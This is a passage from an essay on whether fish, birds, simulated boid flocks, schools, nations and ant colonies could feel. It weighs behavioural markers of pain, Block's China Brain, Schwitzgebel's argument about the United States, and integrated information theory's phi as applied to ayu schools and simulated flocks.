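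Mason and Lavery counted 43 published responses to a 2016 article in which Key again denied that fish feel pain, and found that 83 per cent took no firm position. Mason and Lavery don't take one either, but they treat the zebrafish in their laboratory as though the fish can suffer, much as Huxley recommended for domestic animals.

The declaration's distinction between birds and fish is reasonable, but it partly reflects which species researchers have studied and how. Nobody has yet reported a fish version of the crow experiment that meets all the conditions Mason and Lavery suggest. The case for birds also looks stronger because people generally think of them as intelligent, although intelligence isn't the same as feeling.

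### The animals beside the boid

Reynolds's boid met almost none of the scientific criteria for consciousness. Some results from experiments on fish and birds are relevant to those criteria, although the experiments weren't designed to test them.

| Criterion | Fish | Birds | Three-rule boid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised perception | Wrasse tell faces apart in photographs | Crows detect faint lights | Receives exact positions |
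| Information available for several uses | Zebrafish later approach a fish they saw in distress | Crows learn only afterwards how to report a light | Uses positions only to steer |
| Attention that depends on its state | Acid makes trout ignore a new object | Starlings treat uncertain lids differently in poorer cages | Runs the same rules in every frame |
| Learning from feedback | Goldfish learn to bump a lever for food | Starlings learn which lids hide good worms | Learns nothing |

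The entries for animals are partial matches. Telling faces apart requires more than a list of positions, but it doesn't prove that a wrasse perceives a whole scene as we do. The starlings' change of judgement isn't quite a change of attention. None of these experiments shows that a fish has a global workspace or a model of its own attention.

Even so, on every row of the table an animal does something that the three rules have no means of doing.

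### When a programmer writes the marker

A programmer could fill these gaps by giving the boid a number called "injury" that rises when it hits something. While the number is high, the boid swims slowly, stops looking for food and rubs its damaged side against the nearest wall. Entering a square labelled "morphine" reduces the number, and the boid remembers the square. A flock of such boids would reproduce the results of Sneddon's zebrafish experiment, including the control groups' results. If the programmer adds a rule that makes a boid freeze when its neighbours do, fear will appear to spread through the flock.

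Like the fit of a rule model, a marker is evidence of feeling only if it is more likely in an agent that feels than in one that doesn't. Suppose that a fish with feelings has a 60 per cent chance of giving up comfort for a painkiller, and that a fish without them has a 20 per cent chance. Seeing a fish do this triples the odds that it feels, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 75 per cent. The boid is programmed to do it and would do so whether or not it felt anything, so its behaviour leaves the odds unchanged.

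Another reason the marker is uninformative about the boid is that we can already see from its code that a number went up and a rule compared it with a threshold. A zebrafish's choice, by contrast, is a clue to brain processes that nobody can see directly. Any reason to think that the boid feels would have to come from the code or the machine running it.

A trout's wound-tending has a connection with human pain that the boid's "injury" number lacks, because the trout's nerves, natural painkillers and version of oxytocin come from ancestors it shares with us. The behaviour also didn't evolve to persuade scientists. Someone might still object that wound-tending is as weak a sign in fish as it is in the boid, since a fish that protects its wounds survives longer whether or not it feels them. This objection has some force, and it is close to what Mason and Lavery say about wound-tending.

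Animals can also produce behavioral signs of pain for an audience. When a fox comes near its nest, a plover may drag one wing along the ground as if it were broken, then fly off unharmed once the fox has followed it far enough away. A dragging wing is normally a fair sign of injury, but here it isn't evidence that the wing hurts. The plover may well feel pain on other occasions, but this display can't be the evidence for that.

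A marker that nobody programmed would be more interesting. Suppose a programmer gave boids bodies that could wear out and let them reproduce with small random changes, and after thousands of generations they began to guard their injuries. Nobody would have copied the behaviour from an animal. It would show that guarding an injury is useful in the simulated world, as it is in the sea, and it would be a good reason to examine what had developed inside the boids. If the guarding came only from another number and a threshold, it would be no better evidence of pain than it was in the hand-written boid.

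## Whether a flock or school as a whole could feel

A starling's brain is made of cells that each respond only to the signals that reach them. If enough cells following local rules can together produce a bird that feels, a large enough flock of birds following local rules might also feel.

In 1965 the philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing that can feel pain has parts that can separately feel pain, so a flock could not feel pain if its birds can. He wanted to exclude "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers". Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, finds that Putnam gives no argument for the rule except that a swarm feeling pain seems absurd. He also repeats an objection by the philosopher Ned Block. Suppose tiny conscious creatures got into your brain and each took over the work of one nerve cell. Putnam's rule implies that you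 would stop feeling anything, even though you would still talk about your feelings as before.

Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, rejects such rules and holds that consciousness in ants would not rule out consciousness in their colony, or vice versa. That seems right as a starting point. If so, the evidence that starlings feel is no reason either to deny feeling to the flock or to attribute it.

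### A nation that imitates a brain

Block thought that some groups obviously don't feel. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block (1978) argues against functionalism, which he describes as the view that a mental state is a disposition to act in certain ways and to enter other mental states, given certain inputs. In the best-known part of the paper, reprinted as *The China Brain*, he imagines an artificial human body. For an hour, the people of China control it by radio, and it does whatever you would have done. Each of a billion citizens has a two-way radio and one simple job. Satellites display a letter that everyone can see. When the letter is G and a particular signal arrives from the body, one citizen sends back a particular command and changes the letter to M.

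Functionalism implies that this system has your experiences. Block doubts that it has any experiences at all, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks it does.

Block admits that intuition is unreliable here, since a lump of grey tissue doesn't seem able to feel either. But we know that we have brains and that we feel, so we can reject that intuition in our own case. He adds that the best explanation of the artificial body's screams is that somebody designed the system to copy us.

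In *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, Sayan (1987) reports Paul and Patricia Churchland's reply that a billion people are far too few, and that an adequate model of a mind would need at least 10 to the power of 30,000,000 people, roughly the number of combined states that a hundred million on-off switches can be in. Intuitions about such a crowd are not worth much, because nobody can picture it. The reply works against Block's version, in which each person handles one line of an enormous table. It works less well against a version with one person for each nerve cell, which would need only about a hundred billion people.

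Whichever side is right, this argument gives little support to the idea that a flock could feel. The nation is a candidate for experience because it has the same organisation as a person, and a flock doesn't have the organisation of even a single starling. A functionalist who thinks the nation would feel can therefore still deny that the flock does. However, Block's point about copying doesn't count against a flock of living birds, because nobody designed it to look like a single animal.

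### Mammoths full of insects

Flocks are harder to exclude from Schwitzgebel's argument, because it doesn't require a group to copy a person. He addresses materialists, who think we have experiences because our matter is organised in the right way.

1. Materialists generally accept that rabbits feel.
2. They should also accept that aliens who behaved much as we do would feel, even if their bodies were very different from ours.
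3. Some of those aliens could be scattered in space or composed of other animals.
4. So being a group doesn't prevent a thing from feeling and, if rabbits feel, the group needn't be clever.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually pick out in brains, at least as fully as a rabbit does.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

For the third step he invents two species. "Supersquids" have brains spread among a thousand detachable limbs, which communicate by light signals while hunting in different parts of the sea. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of nerve cells. Antheads think at about a tenth of our speed, hold political office and enjoy Shakespeare, though no single insect knows who Shakespeare was.

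The fifth step relies partly on comparing the number of connections in a human brain with the number in the United States. A human brain has about 10¹¹ nerve cells with some 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ in total. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, whose eyes each contain about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If 1/300 of what those cells detect comes from other people in the relevant way, that also makes 10¹⁴ connections. The country also uses its information when it pursues goals, counts its members, watches for asteroids and announces its positions to other countries.

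A flock falls well short at this step. The largest flock that Ballerini and colleagues analysed had about 2,600 starlings, each responding to six or seven neighbours, which gives at most about 18,000 links. Counting the cells in every starling's eyes, as Schwitzgebel does for people, would give a far bigger number, but hardly any of that information affects how the birds fly. Each bird mostly picks up where its neighbours are and which way they are turning. Fear can also spread through a shoal of zebrafish, which adds a little.

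A flock also has no part that keeps track of the whole flock's condition or compares one course of action with another. It can split around a falcon and close up again, but that is only a response of a sort. Starlings gather at dusk, and the flock ends when they drop into the roost, so it has little chance to learn from an encounter with a falcon. A short life doesn't by itself defeat the case for experience, since Block's nation runs for only an hour. But a flock starts with almost nothing, whereas Block's nation starts with a copy of somebody's memories and habits.

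Schwitzgebel also reports an objection from Chalmers that applies especially to flocks. Suppose a mammoth's hump contained two intelligent creatures who talk to each other, instead of ten million insects. Nearly all of the mammoth's intelligence would come from one or other of these two drivers, rather than from how they are connected. We might then think that the drivers have experience but the mammoth doesn't. Chalmers suggests, without endorsing the idea, that the United States may be like this. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's visual system also does most of the processing needed to spot a snake before it passes on the result, and that the country's members exchange vastly more information than two drivers could. The second half of this reply fails for a flock, because each starling sees, balances, flaps and recognises falcons on its own, and the connections between starlings add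 little more than coordination.

A flock could therefore lack experience even if the United States had it. Schwitzgebel isn't sure that the United States does, and allows that he may only have shown that materialists need better criteria, or that nobody should trust grand theories about such strange cases. Kammerer tries to supply a criterion in his reply, *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel objects in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that Kammerer's principle may not exclude real groups and looks ad hoc.

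### What phi measures

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory replaces this weighing of features with a single number, phi (Φ), which is supposed to measure how conscious a system is.

To calculate phi, we describe a system as a set of units, each of which affects the next state of some of the others. We calculate how tightly the system's present state constrains its past and future. Then we divide the units into two parts, cut the signals from one part to the other by replacing them with random noise, and calculate this constraint again. We repeat this for every possible cut, in each direction. Phi is the smallest change that any cut makes, so it is zero if some cut changes nothing.

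Two units are enough to show how this works. Call them A and B, and let each be either on or off. Suppose that at every step each copies the other. If A is on and B is off, then at the next step A will be off and B on. If noise replaces the signal from A to B, B's next state becomes a coin toss, and one bit of information about the future disappears. Cutting the signal from B to A does the same damage, so phi is above zero. Other wiring gives other results:

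| Wiring | Loss from cutting A to B | Loss from cutting B to A | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 1 bit | 1 bit | Above zero |
| A copies itself, B copies A | 1 bit | None | Zero |
| Each unit copies itself | None | None | Zero |

The full theory also counts information about the past and measures the damage in a more complicated way, but these zeros remain zeros.

If both units start on, they stay on forever in all three versions. The pairs would look identical to an observer, but only one has any integrated information, because phi depends on what the parts would do to each other in every possible state, including states that never occur. Any system in which signals run only one way has a phi of zero, so the theory is clearly open to Doerig and colleagues' objection about loops.

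### Only the largest phi counts

A starling's brain and the flock it belongs to could both have integrated information (phi) above zero. Under Tononi's exclusion rule, when one integrated system lies inside another, only the one with more integrated information has experience.

If each starling in a flock had a phi of 40 and the flock as a whole had a phi of 2, the theory would imply that each starling feels but the flock does not. I made up these figures because nobody has calculated phi for a starling's brain, and exact calculations become impractical beyond seven or eight units. But the cells in a bird's brain affect each other through far more and far faster loops than the birds in a flock do, so each bird probably has a higher phi than the flock.

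Tononi's rule has the strange consequence that if a group integrated more information than any of its members, the members would lose consciousness. Schwitzgebel imagines this happening to voters in an enormously complicated election, perhaps because of one extra postal vote, without anybody noticing. Likewise, if one more starling raised a flock's phi from 39 to 41, above that of any single bird, the flock would begin to feel and the birds would stop feeling, though they would fly on as before. Tononi defends the rule partly by calling it absurd that two people talking could give rise to a group mind. Schwitzgebel argues that this objection is weak coming from someone who accepts that a photodiode, a simple light detector, could have a tiny amount of consciousness.

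For a simulated flock, the theory applies to the physical parts of the computer. A boid is a set of stored numbers, and it affects another boid only when the machine's circuits fetch both sets and do the arithmetic. Reynolds's program switches those circuits on and off in a certain order, but it doesn't rewire them. Under the theory, any assessment of the simulated flock must therefore be based on the machine's wiring, which is the same whether the machine is running boids, a payroll or a detailed simulation of a starling's brain. Phi can vary with the circuits' state, but giving the boids a fourth rule, or even a global workspace, doesn't change the wiring.

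Chalmers, by contrast, would judge the simulated brain by its organisation. The two theories also differ about robots. If every member of a flock were a robot with its own processor and a radio link to its neighbours, those links would be physical connections, and integrated information theory could be applied to the flock as a real group.

### Four ayu are not like three

Several researchers have calculated phi for small schools of real fish. For *Finding continuity and discontinuity in fish schools via integrated information theory*, Niizato, Sakamoto and colleagues (2020) filmed young ayu, a fish widely farmed in Japan, in schools of two to five in a shallow tank three metres square. They made four recordings of schools of three fish and three recordings of each other size, each lasting 10 to 15 minutes.

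A nerve cell is either firing or not, but a swimming fish has no obvious on and off states, so Niizato and colleagues had to define them. They counted a fish as on if another fish was within a certain distance, another fish was within its field of view, and it was turning at or above a minimum rate. If any of these conditions failed, the fish was off. For the main results they set the minimum turning rate to zero, so every fish met that condition, and tried many combinations of distance and field of view.

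If the leader of a school of five sees no other fish and the other four each see at least one, the school's state is 01111. Niizato and colleagues recorded the state every twentieth of a second and worked out how likely each state was to follow each of the others. They then calculated phi, assuming that every fish affected every other fish and its own next state.

| School size | Average phi, 36-degree blind spot | Average phi, all-round view |
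|---|---|---|
| 2 fish | 0.002 | 0.176 |
| 3 fish | 0.030 | 0.112 |
| 4 fish | 0.517 | 0.124 |
| 5 fish | 1.470 | 0.391 |

Pairs and trios had a higher phi when each fish was defined as having an all-round view than when it was defined as having a blind spot. The reverse was true for schools of four and five. Two more familiar measures of shared information showed no such reversal between three fish and four.

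Niizato and colleagues connect the break with leadership. When exactly one fish in a school of four was off, it was the fish in front 94 per cent of the time with the blind spot in the table, and 13 per cent of the time with an all-round view. The least damaging cut also tended to separate the fish that was off from the rest.

They then ran the same analysis on boids, with speeds and random errors chosen to match the fish. Although the boids' tracks looked much like those of the ayu, their phi was generally higher, depended less on the distance setting and showed no break between three and four.

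The phi results don't show that schools of four feel something and schools of three hardly anything. When Niizato and colleagues turned off the rules connecting the boids, so that each one ignored the others, they expected phi to fall to zero, but it stayed above zero and rose with the number of boids. This is partly because of how the states are coded. With an all-round view, if one fish is close enough to another to be on, the other must be on too, so a state such as 1000, with only one fish on, can never occur. The calculation counts this regularity as integration, although it comes from the definition of "on" and would appear even among fish that ignored each other.

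The connections among the fish are an assumption as well. In a preprint of the study, Niizato and colleagues (2018) left out each fish's effect on itself, which the published version includes. They left it out again in a follow-up, *Four-Types of IIT-Induced Group Integrity of Plecoglossus altivelis* (2020), where they also point out that their coding doesn't record why a fish is in the "off" state. These choices are reasonable for a study of group movement, but integrated information theory is about a system's actual causal connections, which the recordings don't reveal.

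Even if the phi calculated for a school were correct, the exclusion rule would require the school to integrate more information than the brain of any fish in it to count as conscious. An analysis that treats each fish as one switch can't show whether it does. The phi calculated for boids describes an imaginary system in which each boid is a physical unit, so it isn't the value the theory would give to the computer running the simulation. Niizato and colleagues use phi to measure what they call "group integrity", and they don't claim that schools are conscious.

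### What a simulated flock "knows"

In *What the flock knows that the birds do not*, Maisto, Nuzzi and Pezzulo (2025) take a statistical boundary in a simulated flock as a sign that the flock has become an agent in its own right, which sounds closer to a mind. They simulated 100 birds on a grid, each heading in one of four directions. Each bird guesses its own heading from its neighbours' headings and acts to reduce its prediction errors, much as animals do in the theory of perception that Seth relies on. As the headings line up, the boundary forms around part of the grid. Once we know the state of the birds on the boundary, knowing the state of those inside doesn't help us infer the state of those outside, or vice versa.

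A predator then appears at a random place for one step, once early in the simulation and again after a large flock has formed. Birds that sense it become stressed and turn at random, and the stress spreads to their neighbours. The large flock became disordered sooner than the early, scattered birds, although the rule for spreading stress was the same in both cases.

To measure what information the flock held about the predator, Maisto and colleagues calculated how much two birds' headings reveal about which quarter of the grid the predator appeared in. They separated the information available from either bird alone from the information available only from both together, and called the latter synergistic information. Suppose two birds fly the same way whenever the predator is in the east, and different ways whenever it is in the west. If every heading is equally common, we can't work out which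 side the predator is on from one bird's heading, but we can from both.

Across 1,000 runs and all 4,950 possible pairs of birds, only the synergistic information rose clearly above chance, and only for the second predator. It was detectable for that predator in pairs up to five squares apart, but not seven, and for the first predator only between immediate neighbours.

This is a real property of the group, and it would be easy to miss by studying one bird at a time. A researcher can extract this information about the predator by comparing two headings, but nothing in the simulation makes that comparison. Similarly, if I post a coded message to Oslo and its key to Lima, the two envelopes together contain the message, but no one would say that the pair has read it. In Chalmers's terms, the information isn't directly available to the flock for controlling what it does, so the flock doesn't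 even have awareness of the predator, let alone experience. Maisto and colleagues call the knowledge "implicit" and make no claim about feeling. They also measured pairs of birds, so their result doesn't show that information about the predator comes together anywhere in the flock as a whole.

### An ant colony as a test of theories

Theories of consciousness can be hard to compare when we apply them only to animals that most people already believe are conscious. An ant colony is a better test because it is a living group that may last for years, and much of what it does depends on how thousands of workers interact.

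| What experience requires | Ant colony | Starling flock |
|---|---|---|
| A brain with a particular anatomy | No | No |
| A living system that maintains itself | Arguably: it gathers food and raises new workers | No: each bird maintains only itself |
| Information available throughout the system | Partly: workers recruit others to food | Barely: a turn passes from neighbour to neighbour |
| A model of its own surroundings | Arguably: it uses food sites efficiently, though no ant need have the whole map | No sign of one |
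| More integrated information than any member | Unknown | Unknown, but unlikely |

The theories disagree much more about the colony than about the flock. A theory that requires a cortex excludes both. The colony is harder for a theory that defines its requirement by function, because its supporters must either accept that a colony might feel or explain what it lacks. They could exclude the colony by requiring information to come together in one central place, but then they would have to say what counts as central in a brain, where no single cell has all the information either.

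Ants working together can solve problems that no ant can solve alone, which suggests that the colony integrates some information. But under the exclusion rule of integrated information theory, the colony can be conscious only if it integrates more information than a single worker's brain, and solving harder problems doesn't show that it does.

The experiments on mood in starlings and honeybees raise the same difficulty for evidence from behaviour. Researchers could teach an ant colony that one smell leads to food and another to something bitter, shake the nest, and then offer a mixture of the two smells. If fewer ants went out to forage, the colony would have passed a version of the starlings' test with grey lids. Anyone who takes the starlings' result as evidence of a felt mood would need a reason not to say the same of the colony. One possible reason is that shaking might make each worker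 more pessimistic, as it seems to do with bees, so the change might be in the individual ants and not in the colony. To find out, researchers could shake only some of the workers and see whether the rest changed their behaviour too. Even if they did, pessimism might just be spreading from ant to ant, as fear does among zebrafish.
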